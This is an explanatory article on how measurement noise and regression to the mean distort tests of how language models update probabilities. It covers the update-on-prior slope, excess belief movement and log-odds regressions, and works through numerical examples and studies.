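# Regression to the mean and measurement noise in tests of how language models update beliefs

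## What a belief-updating test measures

A belief-updating test measures how someone revises a probability after seeing new evidence. Psychologists and economists built such tests for people. Researchers now also run them on large language models, because people increasingly ask these models to weigh evidence, for instance to forecast an event or judge a scientific paper. The tester asks the model for a probability, shows it some evidence, asks again, and looks at how the change depends on the first answer.

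A language model often gives a different number when asked the same question again. If its first answer was unusually high, that was probably partly due to chance, so its second answer will tend to be lower even if the evidence shown between the two answers was worthless. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and a tester who overlooks it can mistake random variation in the answers for unsound reasoning.

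### The test, step by step

*Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) reports an experiment on 240 everyday scenarios, each with one sentence that strengthens a hypothesis and one that weakens it. In its introductory example, the ground is wet and passers-by are holding umbrellas, so it has probably rained, but news of a water-splashing festival nearby makes rain less likely. One call to the model collects the prior, the probability before the new sentence, and separate calls collect the posterior, the probability after it. Jhang points out that a model that starts at 100% has no room to move up, so a strengthening sentence will seem to have no effect.

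The update is the posterior minus the prior. With a prior and an update for each of many questions, the tester can fit a straight line:

update = β₀ + β₁ × prior + error

The coefficient β₁ is the update-on-prior slope, which equals the covariance of updates and priors divided by the variance of the priors. If β₁ is +0.1, the average update is 0.05 higher for questions with a prior of 0.8 than for questions with a prior of 0.3.

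*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) proposes this slope, which it calls the Martingale Score, as a general measure of rationality in language models. The questions came from forecasting sites, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, and acceptance decisions at a machine-learning conference. A second model, acting as judge, read the reasoning and assigned a probability to each step, starting with a blank entry for the initial belief. The tested models were not asked for numbers. The "evidence" was mostly the tested model's own reasoning, or a debate between two copies of that model.

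Researchers usually interpret the slope by its sign. A positive slope means that high beliefs tend to rise and low ones to fall, which He and colleagues call entrenchment. A zero slope counts as rational. A negative slope means the reverse of entrenchment and counts as overcorrection. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) interprets the slope the same way in tests of models that choose the next batch of laboratory experiments, and calls a negative slope over-reaction to new data.

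### Why a rational slope should be zero

The argument for zero relies on the martingale property, which is that a rational agent's expected posterior equals its prior. Akke and colleagues explain that this holds because an agent that expects its best guess to rise after the next result should already have raised it.

In one step of an example from *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019), an observer gives a claim a probability of 0.25 before seeing a signal that is either "high" or "low". The signal is high 75% of the time if the claim is true and 25% of the time if it is false.

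- The high signal has a probability of 0.25 × 0.75 + 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.375. By Bayes' rule the observer then moves to 0.1875 / 0.375 = 0.5.
- The low signal has a probability of 0.625. The observer then moves to 0.0625 / 0.625 = 0.1.

The average posterior is 0.375 × 0.5 + 0.625 × 0.1 = 0.25, which equals the prior. The same holds for any prior and any signal, provided the observer applies Bayes' rule. The average update is then zero at every prior, so updates and priors have no covariance and the slope is zero, as He and colleagues prove.

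The common statement of the property, "you cannot predict the direction of your next update", is right only if "direction" means the average change. In the example the belief falls five times in eight, but the rises are larger (+0.25 against −0.15). For an observer who starts at 0.75 the pattern is reversed, and the belief rises five times in eight. A test that recorded only whether each belief went up or down would therefore wrongly classify this rational observer as entrenched. He and colleagues considered such a test and dropped it because it ignored the size of updates and gave erratic results, but the arithmetic shows that it would also have been wrong in principle.

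The same example shows why a negative slope suggests overreaction. If the observer treats the signal as right nine times in ten when it is right only three times in four, a high signal lifts a belief of 0.25 to 0.75 and a low one drops it to about 0.04, for an average of 0.30. A belief that starts at 0.75 falls to 0.70 on average. Exaggerating the evidence pulls beliefs towards the middle on average, and the slope across these two priors is −0.21. An observer who treats the signal as right only six times in ten underreacts, and the slope is about +0.05.

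Some violations of the martingale property don't affect the slope. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) analyses people who only partly trust what they know about a source. In its model, every violation takes one of three forms: beliefs drift towards one answer, extreme priors become more extreme, or extreme priors become milder. Entrenchment corresponds to the second form and overcorrection to the third. A drift towards "yes" of the same size at every prior changes β₀ but not the slope.

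A zero slope doesn't prove good updating either. A model that ignores all evidence and repeats its prior never updates, so its slope is exactly zero. Augenblick and Rabin acknowledge that someone who misses or ignores a signal can also pass their test, which compares how far beliefs move with how much uncertainty they resolve.

### Whose expectations?

The martingale property holds in the agent's own expectations. The 0.375 above is the observer's probability of seeing a high signal, and it depends on the observer's prior of 0.25. A tester who averages over real questions uses real-world frequencies instead. The agent's expectations match those frequencies if its priors are calibrated, meaning that claims it rates at 0.25 come true 25% of the time, and if it is right about how often each kind of evidence turns up. Augenblick and Rabin ensure this match by assuming a prior equal to the objective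 probability.

A miscalibrated model's probabilities can fall predictably even if it gives the same answer every time and applies Bayes' rule perfectly. For example, suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.9 to events that happen 70% of the time, then receives a signal that is correct 75% of the time. Its probability rises to 0.964 after a high signal, which indicates that the event will happen, and falls to 0.75 after a low one. If high signals arrived 70% of the time, as its prior implies, its average posterior would stay at 0.9. Because the events are less common than the prior implies, high signals arrive only 60% of the time, and the average posterior is 0.879. If the evidence settled the question outright, the average posterior would be 0.7, a predictable fall of 0.2.

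The table also includes an underconfident model for comparison. The slopes are calculated assuming that half the questions are mirror images of the other half, so the overconfident model also assigns a probability of 0.1 to events that happen 30% of the time.

| Stated prior | Events that happen | Evidence | Average posterior | Average update | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 70% | right 3 times in 4 | 0.879 | −0.021 | −0.05 |
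| 0.9 | 70% | decisive | 0.700 | −0.200 | −0.50 |
| 0.7 | 90% | right 3 times in 4 | 0.744 | +0.044 | +0.22 |
| 0.7 | 90% | decisive | 0.900 | +0.200 | +1.00 |

Overconfident priors make a model appear to overcorrect, and underconfident priors make it appear entrenched. Both models have a real flaw, but it is in their priors, and the slope makes it look like a flaw in how they responded to the evidence.

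Molavi (2021), in *The Empirical Content of Bayesianism*, asks which patterns of belief could have come from Bayes' rule under some set of assumptions about the signals, right or wrong. When there are finitely many possible answers and the prior rules none of them out, any pattern could have. The average posterior must equal the prior (the martingale property) only if agents also have correct beliefs about how signals are distributed. He et al. cite this paper for the claim that the martingale property is the defining characteristic of Bayesian rationality, but they leave out the condition about correct beliefs. Molavi (2025), in *Misspecified Bayesianism*, suggests that many updating rules that look non-Bayesian are indistinguishable from Bayesian updating under mistaken assumptions.

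This matters most for value-laden questions that nobody will ever settle. The Martingale Score is attractive because it needs no correct answers, so a tester can apply it to these questions, but nobody can check whether the priors on them were calibrated. With forecasting questions, a tester can at least check calibration once the outcomes are known.

A test can avoid relying on calibration by drawing its evidence from the model's own expectations. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had models answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row, adding each answer to the text the model saw before giving the next. Because the model generates the evidence itself, its average probabilities should stay flat whatever the truth is. With Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on a commonsense question, these averages drifted for roughly the first five answers and then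 settled. The method cleanly tests whether a model is consistent with itself, but it reveals little about how the model handles outside evidence.

### Regression to the mean

Apart from calibration, the recorded prior may be the model's belief plus some random error. The history of this problem starts in 1886, when the English polymath Francis Galton published a comparison of the heights of 928 adult children and their parents. For the parents, he used the average height of each couple after scaling up the mothers' heights. Unusually tall couples had tall children, but the children were only about two thirds as far above average as their parents. Galton called this "regression towards mediocrity", which is where the statistical term "regression" comes from.

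If two measurements have a similar spread and correlate imperfectly, cases picked for being extreme on one will, on average, be less extreme on the other, whichever was taken first. Galton supposed that this happened with height because children inherit partly from more distant, more ordinary ancestors. But unusually tall children also had parents who were, on average, closer to ordinary height than the children were, and a child's growth can't have affected its parents' height.

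A repeated exam shows the mechanism more simply. Suppose the marks in a large class average 50, and each mark is the sum of a student's ability and that day's luck. Both follow a bell curve, with a standard deviation of 10 marks for ability and 5 for luck. Students who scored 75 have an average ability of 70 and had an average of 5 marks of good luck. If they sit an equivalent exam the next week without any further study, their luck will average zero, so they will average 70. Those who scored 25 the first time will average 30. Someone who saw only the two sets of marks might wrongly conclude that doing well had made the first group lazy and doing badly had made the second group work harder.

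For probabilities, the counterpart of ability is the latent belief: the probability a model would give on average over repeated, independent askings of the same question in the same state of information. The stated belief is the single number from one asking, or from one reading of an output by a judge model. The difference between them is elicitation noise. The classical error model is then:

stated belief = latent belief + elicitation noise

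The noise averages zero, is unrelated to the latent belief, and is independent from one answer to the next. Akke and colleagues use a version of this model, as do Augenblick and Rabin. Language models usually produce text by random sampling, which adds noise to their answers. In the study by He and colleagues, the judge's scores were also sampled, so the same reasoning could have received different scores on different runs.

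The noise averages zero by the definition of the latent belief, but the other assumptions can fail. Probabilities stop at 0 and 1, so a model whose latent belief is 0.98 can report a number far below that but at most 0.02 above it. Augenblick and Rabin note that the noise has to shrink as beliefs approach either end, and Akke and colleagues treat the simple model as an approximation there. Independence is plausible when the prior and the posterior are collected in separate calls. It is much less plausible when a judge gives both numbers in a single response, since one misreading of the argument could push them in the same direction.

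One could also object to calling the scatter "noise". Augenblick and Rabin remark that if large fluctuations are random changes in a person's genuine beliefs, it may be fair to conclude that the person is not Bayesian. The same could be said of a model that answers 0.6 and then 0.8 without any new evidence. This inconsistency is a real defect, and it harms anyone who relies on a single answer. But it is different from giving evidence too much weight, and a test for overweighting should not come out positive because of inconsistency alone.

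How much the noise matters depends on its size relative to the real differences between questions. Reliability expresses this as a share between 0 and 1:

reliability = variance of latent beliefs / (variance of latent beliefs + variance of noise)

Reliability is the variance of the latent beliefs divided by the variance of the stated beliefs, which includes noise. In the exam example, it is 100 / (100 + 25) = 0.8, so students keep, on average, 80% of their distance from the average when they sit the exam a second time. A model has the same reliability if its latent beliefs have a standard deviation of 0.2 across questions and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, since 0.04 / 0.05 = 0.8. If the noise stays the same but the latent beliefs on another set of questions have a standard deviation of only 0.1, reliability drops to 0.5. Reliability depends on both the model and the question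 set, so a figure from one benchmark does not carry over to another.

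## How a noisy prior makes rational updating look like overcorrection

If a model's stated priors have a reliability of 0.8, the slope of update on prior can be −0.20 even when the model updates its beliefs perfectly. This happens because the tester uses the stated prior both as the predictor and to calculate the update, by subtracting it from the posterior. If a stated prior is too high by chance, the measured update is too low by the same amount.

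Suppose a model's latent belief is 0.3 on half the questions and 0.7 on the rest, and each stated prior is 0.1 too high or 0.1 too low with equal probability. The tester then shows the model irrelevant evidence, and the model correctly leaves its belief unchanged.

| Latent belief | Error in the prior | Stated prior | Average stated posterior | Average update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | +0.1 |
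| 0.3 | +0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| 0.7 | −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | +0.1 |
| 0.7 | +0.1 | 0.8 | 0.7 | −0.1 |

The four rows are equally common. The covariance of updates and stated priors is −0.01 and the variance of the stated priors is 0.05, so regressing updates on stated priors gives a slope of −0.20, even though none of the model's latent beliefs moved.

### The derivation

Let P be the latent prior and U the latent update, meaning the change in the latent belief. Let e₁ be the error in the stated prior and e₂ the error in the stated posterior. The tester records:

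stated prior = P + e₁

stated update = (P + U + e₂) − (P + e₁) = U + e₂ − e₁

The prior's error has a plus sign in the first line and a minus sign in the second, which is where Akke and colleagues locate the bias. Under the classical error model, the errors are unrelated to the latent beliefs, to the latent updates and to each other, so most of the terms in the covariance vanish:

covariance of stated update and stated prior = Cov(U, P) − Var(e₁)

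variance of stated prior = Var(P) + Var(e₁)

Let b be the true slope, the one the tester would get from the latent beliefs. Then Cov(U, P) = b × Var(P). If R stands for reliability, noise accounts for the remaining share, 1 − R, of the variance of the stated prior. Dividing the covariance by the variance gives:

observed slope = R × b − (1 − R)

Noise multiplies the true slope b by R and adds a negative term unrelated to updating. A rational model has b = 0, so its observed slope is −(1 − R).

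Fontanari and Santos (2025), in *When correcting for regression to the mean is worse than no correction*, derive the same result for biological measurements. They note that the bias doesn't depend on how much the true changes vary from case to case. In a belief test, the spurious slope is therefore the same size whether the evidence is weak or strong, even though strong evidence may move a rational model's beliefs a long way in both directions.

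Their illustration uses blood pressure, with a standard deviation of 13.6 between patients and 9.1 between readings of the same patient. Reliability is then about 0.69, and the slope of change on starting value is about −0.31 even if a treatment lowers pressure by the same average amount at every starting value. *Assessing the Relationship between the Baseline Value of a Continuous Variable* (Chiolero, Paradis and colleagues, 2013) reports that many trials of blood-pressure drugs found larger falls in patients who started higher, and that researchers mistakenly concluded the drugs were more potent in those patients. The association disappeared under a more suitable analysis.

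This negative slope is consistent with the standard result that noise in an explanatory variable pulls a slope towards zero but not below it. If the tester regresses the posterior on the prior, a rational model should have a slope of 1, and noise pulls that down to R. The update is the posterior minus the prior, so its slope is exactly 1 lower, at R − 1, which equals −(1 − R). Regressing the posterior instead of the update therefore doesn't solve the problem. The tester would get 0.8 where a rational model should have 1, and could draw the same wrong conclusion.

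Some researchers blame the subtraction itself, and call the problem "mathematical coupling". Lega, Cattaneo and Costantini (2022), in *How to Test the Association Between Baseline Performance Level*, drew 50 pairs of unrelated random numbers and correlated the first number in each pair with the difference between the two. The correlation was −0.67. In their field, brain stimulation, a researcher could mistake this for a treatment that helps weak performers most. But in a belief test, a posterior unrelated to the prior would be a real failure, because a rational posterior should equal the prior on average. Subtracting the prior therefore biases a belief test only when the prior is measured with error.

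The proof by He and colleagues that a rational slope is zero is correct, but it can give false reassurance because it treats the prior as exogenous, meaning uncorrelated with the regression's error term. A noisy recorded prior is correlated with the error term, because the prior contains +e₁ and the error term contains −e₁. The martingale property can therefore hold exactly for a model's latent beliefs but fail for the stated beliefs used in the regression. Akke and colleagues point out that the earlier paper doesn't mention this bias. They credit Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, with discovering it during a search for bugs, though the fix it proposed was incomplete.

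### A worked example

The earlier model has a reliability of 0.8, with a standard deviation of 0.20 for its latent priors and 0.10 for its noise. Suppose its latent priors also average 0.5 across questions.

- If the model is rational, the observed slope is 0.8 × 0 − 0.2 = −0.20.
- If it is truly entrenched, with b = +0.10, the observed slope is 0.08 − 0.20 = −0.12.
- If it truly overcorrects, with b = −0.10, the observed slope is −0.08 − 0.20 = −0.28.

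The entrenched model is the worrying case because its observed slope has the wrong sign. Its beliefs move further in the direction they already lean, but the tester would report that it overcorrects. The observed slope is positive only when b exceeds (1 − R) / R, the ratio of the noise variance to the latent variance. That ratio is 0.25 here, so entrenchment with b below 0.25 looks like overcorrection.

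The table shows what happens with other amounts of noise. The latent priors keep their standard deviation of 0.20 throughout.

| Noise SD | Reliability | Observed slope, rational model | Observed slope, b = +0.10 | Entrenchment needed for a positive slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.94 | −0.06 | +0.04 | 0.06 |
| 0.10 | 0.80 | −0.20 | −0.12 | 0.25 |
| 0.15 | 0.64 | −0.36 | −0.30 | 0.56 |
| 0.20 | 0.50 | −0.50 | −0.45 | 1.00 |

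Doubling the noise from 0.05 to 0.10 more than triples the spurious slope, because the formula uses variances. The spurious slope also depends on the questions. On the earlier question set, where reliability is only 0.5, a rational model's slope is −0.50. A model could therefore seem to overcorrect more on one benchmark than on another simply because its beliefs on the first are closer together.

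Tests of people are often very noisy. Lega and colleagues consider a task where 40% of the variance in baseline scores is error, which they describe as not uncommon in their field. A true association of 0.01 would then appear as −0.394, which is large enough to be statistically significant with just over 25 participants.

The same numbers apply to individual answers. Suppose the tester collects all the questions on which the model stated 0.9. Some have a latent belief of 0.8 and came out 0.1 too high, and others have a latent belief close to 1 and came out 0.1 too low. Latent beliefs cluster around 0.5, so there are far more near 0.8 than near 1, about seven times as many if they follow a bell curve. The average latent belief behind a stated 0.9 is therefore nearer the middle:

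0.5 + 0.8 × (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.82

If the tester asks again without showing any evidence, the answers to these questions will average 0.82, an apparent fall of 0.08. Questions with a stated prior of 0.1 will rise by 0.08 in the same way. The truly entrenched model's beliefs also appear to fall. Its average latent belief rises by 0.032, from 0.82 to 0.852, assuming no general drift, but the tester compares that with the stated 0.9 and records a fall of 0.048.

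The figure of 0.82 assumes bell curves, which are only an approximation for probabilities. The slope depends only on variances and covariances, so the four-row table also gives exactly −0.20, even though it looks nothing like a bell curve.

### Why more questions don't help

Testers usually deal with noise by collecting more data, but with more questions the estimated slope settles at −0.20, not at zero. A large study would therefore find a highly significant result that is wrong, where a small one might find nothing.

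The posterior's error, e₂, appears in the update but not in the prior, so it scatters the points around the line without tilting it. The next table gives the range in which 95% of estimates would fall for the rational model of the worked example, again with worthless evidence. The posterior's noise varies while the prior's stays at 0.10.

| Posterior noise SD | Average slope | Range with 100 questions | Range with 10,000 questions |
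|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.20 | −0.28 to −0.12 | −0.21 to −0.19 |
| 0.10 | −0.20 | −0.32 to −0.08 | −0.21 to −0.19 |
| 0.20 | −0.20 | −0.39 to −0.01 | −0.22 to −0.18 |

Averaging repeated answers matters more for the prior than for the posterior, because noise in the prior biases the slope. A tester who averages twenty answers for the posterior but asks for the prior only once gets a more precise but still biased estimate of the slope. This would be a natural mistake, because the posterior comes after the evidence and so seems to need the most care.

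### When the prior and posterior share an error

So far the two errors have been independent. If they are correlated, part of the prior's error also appears in the posterior and cancels out in the subtraction. With a correlation of r and equal variances, the covariance gains a term of r × Var(e₁), and the formula becomes:

observed slope = R × b − (1 − r)(1 − R)

In the worked example, a correlation of 0.5 between the errors in the two answers halves the rational model's spurious slope to −0.10. With a correlation of 1, both answers are wrong by the same amount, so the update has no error and the slope is zero. The truly entrenched model would show a slope of −0.02 with a correlation of 0.5 and +0.08 with a correlation of 1. The last slope is still below the true 0.10 because the noise spreads out the stated priors.

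Besides a judge's misreading, shared error can arise when a model sees its own first answer before giving the second. *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (2026) isolates the effect of a visible first answer. The researchers kept an intensive-care patient's current clinical evidence fixed and changed only the stated prior risk of needing a ventilator, which was 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%. The model's next estimate shifted with the stated risk. The result was similar for a second group of patients, who were at risk of circulatory deterioration.

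The supplied numbers in that experiment were deliberate, but a randomly high first answer left in the conversation could have the same effect. That would shrink the spurious slope but would hardly be an improvement. If a model picks a number with a large random component, then sticks to it because its first answer is still in the conversation, its slope could be close to zero. A tester would call the model rational, even though its final answer depends on chance. In the clinical experiment, estimates were less accurate when an extreme supplied prior pointed away from the patient's actual outcome than when it pointed towards it.

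If the errors in the prior and posterior are correlated and the posterior's errors are larger, noise can even make a rational model look entrenched. This could happen if a judge slightly misreads the opening of an argument and misreads the conclusion more badly in the same direction. With correlated errors, the spurious term is −(1 − k)(1 − R), where k is the covariance of the two errors divided by the variance of the prior's error. If the error standard deviations are 0.10 and 0.20 and the correlation is 0.8, k is 1.6 and a rational model's slope is +0.12. Noise reliably pushes the slope down only if k is below 1, as it is when the errors are independent.

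### Sorting questions into high and low groups

Instead of running a regression, some testers sort the questions into groups, such as those with a prior above 0.5 and those with a prior below it, and compare how much each group moved. This may not be safer, because noise in the prior affects which group a question ends up in.

In the worked example, still with no useful evidence, the questions above 0.5 have an average stated prior of 0.68, and their posteriors average 0.64. The questions below 0.5 go from 0.32 to 0.36. The gap between the groups shrinks by a fifth, which matches the slope of −0.20. Some questions landed in the high group because their error was positive, and that error doesn't recur in the posterior. (In the four-row table a split at 0.5 would do no harm, because an error of 0.1 never carries a question across the line. With a continuous spread of beliefs, some questions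 always lie close enough to cross.)

Lega and colleagues demonstrate this by treating their 50 random pairs as scores before and after brain stimulation that does nothing. They split the imaginary participants at the median of the first score. The low scorers improved and the high scorers got worse, both with p = 0.008. A researcher could easily report that stimulation helps low performers and harms high performers.

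Groups with more extreme first measurements move further toward the mean. *Regression to the mean* (2005), a methods paper in epidemiology, finds that the effect becomes more noticeable as measurement error grows and when researchers follow up only cases selected on their first value. A tester who wants to find out whether a model abandons strong opinions too easily might select questions this way, showing counterarguments only where the model stated a prior above 0.8. In the worked example, those questions start at an average of 0.90 and fall to 0.82 even if the counterarguments have no effect. The test leaves out the low-prior questions, which would rise by the same amount, so the tester has less reason to suspect regression to the mean. *Regressive research* warns of a similar error in psychology, where researchers studying unconscious mental processes select participants after the fact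 by their scores on a noisy measure of awareness.

Sorting by the posterior reverses the pattern. If the tester selects questions with a stated posterior above 0.8, their average prior is 0.82 and their average posterior is 0.90, so the same answers now suggest entrenchment. When the two sets of answers differ only by noise, the apparent bias depends entirely on which set the tester used for sorting.

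### Telling the artefact from real overcorrection

A negative slope can also be real. The observer described earlier who exaggerates the evidence has a slope of −0.21, almost the same as the −0.20 that inconsistent answers produce for the rational model in the worked example. If a model both exaggerates the evidence and answers inconsistently, with a true slope of −0.21 and a reliability of 0.8, the observed slope is about −0.37.

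When there is no new evidence, an agent that overreacts to evidence should have a slope of zero, but the noise artefact remains at full size. *Many continuous variables should be analyzed using the relative scale* makes this comparison with patients. It examines whether inhaled drugs that prevent the airways from narrowing after exercise help more when the narrowing is worse. In four studies, 45 participants took the exercise test twice on a placebo, so there was no treatment effect to find, yet the slope was −0.153. With the drug it was −0.691. Adjusting for measurement error changed these slopes to −0.049 and −0.653, so noise accounts for most of the placebo slope and very little of the drug slope.

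Priors that are too extreme are harder to separate from noise, because noise also makes stated priors too extreme. Suppose the latent beliefs in the worked example are perfectly calibrated. Events the model assigns a probability of 0.9 will then happen only 82% of the time, and a calibration check on single answers will make the model look overconfident. Asking the same question again distinguishes the two cases. If the 0.9 was partly noise, further answers will average 0.82. If the model holds a belief of 0.9 about events that happen 82% of the time, further answers will stay around 0.9, and the belief will fall on average only when informative evidence arrives.

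Economists have faced the same question with professional forecasters. In *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2020) studied 22 series of forecasts of quantities such as inflation, unemployment and interest rates. They checked whether a forecaster's latest revision predicted the forecast error (the outcome minus the forecast). For most series, upward revisions tended to be followed by outcomes below the forecast, which they interpret as overreaction. They estimate that forecasters respond to news about 50% more strongly than they should. They favor the explanation that people give too much weight to outcomes that the news has made more likely, though other economists have suggested that forecasters overestimate the precision of their private information.

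Measurement error could also produce this pattern. If a recorded forecast is too high by chance, the revision is too high and the outcome minus the forecast is too low, so the same error again enters with opposite signs. In *Quantifying noise in survey expectations*, Juodis and Kučinskas (2023) asked how much measurement error would be needed to produce the negative results if forecasters were rational. They found that measurement error would have to make up most of the noise they could detect in inflation forecasts. They thought this unlikely, since noise probably has several sources, and concluded that the evidence of overreaction holds up.

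The same reasoning applies to the update-on-prior slope. If a model is rational and its errors are independent, a slope of −0.20 requires noise to make up 20% of the variance of its stated priors, and a slope of −0.60 requires 60%. In the worked example, where the stated priors have a standard deviation of 0.22, the noise would need a standard deviation of 0.10 for the first slope and 0.17 for the second. If repeated answers to the same question vary by much less than that, noise can't fully explain the slope.

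Ruling out noise doesn't establish overreaction. Jenkins and Cardei (2026), in *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration*, gave seven language models increasing amounts of background on 40 questions from Manifold, a prediction market, and averaged three forecasts at each stage. Models that started with a higher probability on the eventual outcome gained less from the background, with a slope of −0.582 across the seven models. Noise made up only 4.1% of the variance in the starting values, and adjusting for it changed the slope only to −0.564. But Jenkins and Cardei measured the probability assigned to the eventual outcome, so a model that started closer to the right answer had less room to improve, which can produce a negative slope without any overreaction.

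A single observed slope is compatible with very different models. Each row below gives an observed slope of −0.20, assuming independent errors:

| Reliability | True slope | Correct description |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | −0.20 | overcorrects |
| 0.9 | −0.11 | overcorrects slightly |
| 0.8 | 0 | shows neither bias |
| 0.7 | +0.14 | entrenched |
| 0.6 | +0.33 | strongly entrenched |

A tester with one prior and one posterior per question can't tell which row applies. Fontanari and Santos explain that two measurements per case are not enough to estimate the error variance, so the tester has to get the reliability from another source.

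## Other measures of updating that the same noise distorts

A tester who distrusts the update-on-prior slope can measure updating in other ways. One method compares the total movement in beliefs to the reduction in uncertainty. Another estimates the weights the model gives its prior and the evidence, and a third compares each update to the one Bayes' rule requires. Noise biases all three, though not always in the same direction.

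### Excess belief movement

Someone who goes from 0.3 to 0.8 and back to 0.3 has changed their mind twice and ended up no more certain than before. Augenblick and Rabin turn this idea into a test. For a series of beliefs about one claim, they define:

movement = sum of (next belief − current belief)²

uncertainty = belief × (1 − belief)

excess movement = movement − (uncertainty at the start − uncertainty at the end)

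Uncertainty is 0.25 for a belief of 0.5 and falls to zero at 0 and 1. A rational agent's excess movement averages zero. To see why, let p be the current belief and q the next one. Multiplying out the brackets shows that, for a single step:

(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q)

The martingale property means that q equals p on average, so the right-hand side averages zero over any number of steps. The rational observer described earlier, who moves from 0.25 to either 0.5 or 0.1, has an average movement of 0.0375. Uncertainty falls by the same amount on average, from 0.1875 to 0.15. The observer who exaggerates the same signal has an average movement of 0.122, which exceeds the average reduction in uncertainty, 0.096, by 0.027.

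The right-hand side is positive when beliefs tend to drift back towards 0.5, so this measure is closely related to the update-on-prior slope. If updates average zero across questions, the average excess for one step is −2 times the covariance of updates and priors. In that case, a negative slope and a positive excess calculated from the same answers are the same finding.

Each recorded move contains the errors of two stated beliefs, so noise with variance σ² raises the average squared move by 2σ². Noise also lowers measured uncertainty by σ², but this cancels when the noise is equally large at the start and the end, leaving the recorded excess too high by 2σ² per step. If the amount of noise varies, Augenblick and Rabin's formula gives a bias in each step of twice the noise variance of the earlier belief, so noise in the prior is again the cause.

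If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.10, it adds 0.02 to the measured movement at each step, or 0.10 over five steps. A rational model that starts at 0.5 and ends up certain should move by 0.25 on average, which is the largest expected movement for any rational model. The tester would record 0.35, which is 40% too much. If the evidence were weak and the expected movement only 0.05, the tester would record 0.15, three times the true amount.

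This bias also grows with the number of times the tester asks. A rational agent's expected movement depends on the total uncertainty the evidence removes, however many pieces the evidence arrives in. If the tester splits a document into twenty passages instead of five and asks after each, the expected movement stays the same, but the noise adds 0.40 instead of 0.10.

These figures assume constant noise, but noise has to shrink as beliefs approach 0 or 1, so they exaggerate the problem there. Augenblick and Rabin simulated a rational person who starts at 0.5 and sees twenty signals, each correct 75% of the time. They made the noise shrink near 0 and 1 and set it so that, at a latent belief of 0.5, 95% of stated beliefs fell within 0.10 of it, a standard deviation of about 0.05. Movement was 8% too high, whereas the constant-noise formula would predict 40%. In the same simulation without noise,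 a person who gave every signal 15% too much weight showed 16% too much movement.

They also applied the test to 3,408 volunteers who forecast 291 geopolitical events and found 20% too much movement. Noise could explain this only if its standard deviation were about 0.13 for beliefs near 0.5, which they consider implausibly high. They add that forecasters with excess movement in the first half of a year tended to have it in the second half too. But this doesn't help to separate bias from noise, because some forecasters may answer more carelessly than others, and that difference would also persist.

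If a question's latent prior is exactly 0.5, then 2p − 1 is zero, so the true excess for the first step averages zero however badly the agent updates. Augenblick and Rabin acknowledge that their test can't detect errors from this starting point. Noise still adds 2σ², so any average excess on that step comes from noise alone.

### Estimating the noise from consecutive moves

Akke and colleagues estimate the noise from the series of beliefs itself and subtract it. If the second of three stated beliefs is too high by chance, the first move is too large by that error and the second is too small by the same amount. If the latent moves are uncorrelated, the product of two consecutive moves averages −σ². Multiplying the average product by −2 gives 2σ², the amount to subtract from the excess at each step.

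Latent moves are uncorrelated for a rational agent, because its last move can't predict its next one. But an agent that overreacts to one signal will tend to come part of the way back after the next, so its consecutive moves tend to have a negative product even without noise. Augenblick and Rabin suggest testing for this correlation to detect overreactions that people soon correct. The same number can therefore be evidence of overreaction or an estimate of noise, depending on what the tester assumes.

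Suppose the exaggerating observer starts at 0.5, reports every belief without error and sees two signals. The first signal moves the belief to 0.9 or 0.1. If it rises to 0.9, the second signal lowers it to 0.805 on average, because the observer was too confident.

- The excess is zero on the first step and 0.076 on the second, an average of 0.038 per step.
- The product of the two moves averages 0.4 × (−0.095) = −0.038, so the correction is 0.076 per step.
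- The corrected excess is 0.038 − 0.076 = −0.038 per step.

The correction makes an observer who overreacts, but whose reports contain no noise, look entrenched. The error is smaller in longer series, but with ten signals the correction still removes about 70% of this observer's real excess. Akke and colleagues couldn't have detected this problem when they checked their method, because they used a simulated rational agent whose latent moves are uncorrelated by design. Since the correction can remove real excess, any excess that survives it is more convincing, but a corrected excess near zero doesn't rule out overreaction.

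The correction can also be too small. If a judge model tends to repeat its misreadings from one step to the next, the errors partly cancel within each move, but they cancel even more in the product. For example, if the noise has a standard deviation of 0.10 and the errors have a correlation of 0.5 one step apart and 0.25 two steps apart, noise adds 0.01 per step and the correction removes only half of it.

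When the estimated noise comes out negative, Akke and colleagues set it to zero. They say this ensures that the correction never moves the result further from zero, but it does when the uncorrected excess is already negative, because subtracting a positive noise estimate makes it more negative. That change is appropriate if the estimate is accurate, since the noise had made the entrenchment look smaller than it was.

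### Log-odds regression and base-rate neglect

Excess movement gives a single number, which can't distinguish a person who gives too much weight to new evidence from one who gives too little weight to the prior. Economists often separate the two with a regression named after David Grether, who studied how people combine prior probabilities with new evidence. It uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p), which is 0 for a probability of 0.5, about 2.2 for 0.9 and about −2.2 for 0.1. On this scale Bayes' rule is simple addition, and the tester estimates two weights:

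posterior log-odds = α × prior log-odds + β × evidence strength + error

Evidence strength is the logarithm of how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. A rational agent has α = 1 and β = 1. An α below 1 indicates base-rate neglect, which means giving too little weight to what was already known. A β above 1 indicates overreaction to the evidence, and a β below 1 indicates underreaction.

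In an example from Augenblick and Rabin, a claim has a prior of 0.2, and a signal that is right four times in five supports it. A rational person moves to 0.5. Someone with α = 0.5 moves to 0.67, and someone with β = 2 moves to 0.8.

Noise in the stated prior pulls the estimate of α towards zero, just as it does the slope in a regression of posterior on prior. When the tester knows the evidence strength exactly and that strength is unrelated to the prior, the estimate is R × α, where R is the reliability of the stated priors in log-odds. A rational model whose stated priors have a reliability of 0.8 therefore gets an α of 0.8 and a β of 1. The tester would conclude that the model interprets evidence perfectly but neglects base rates.

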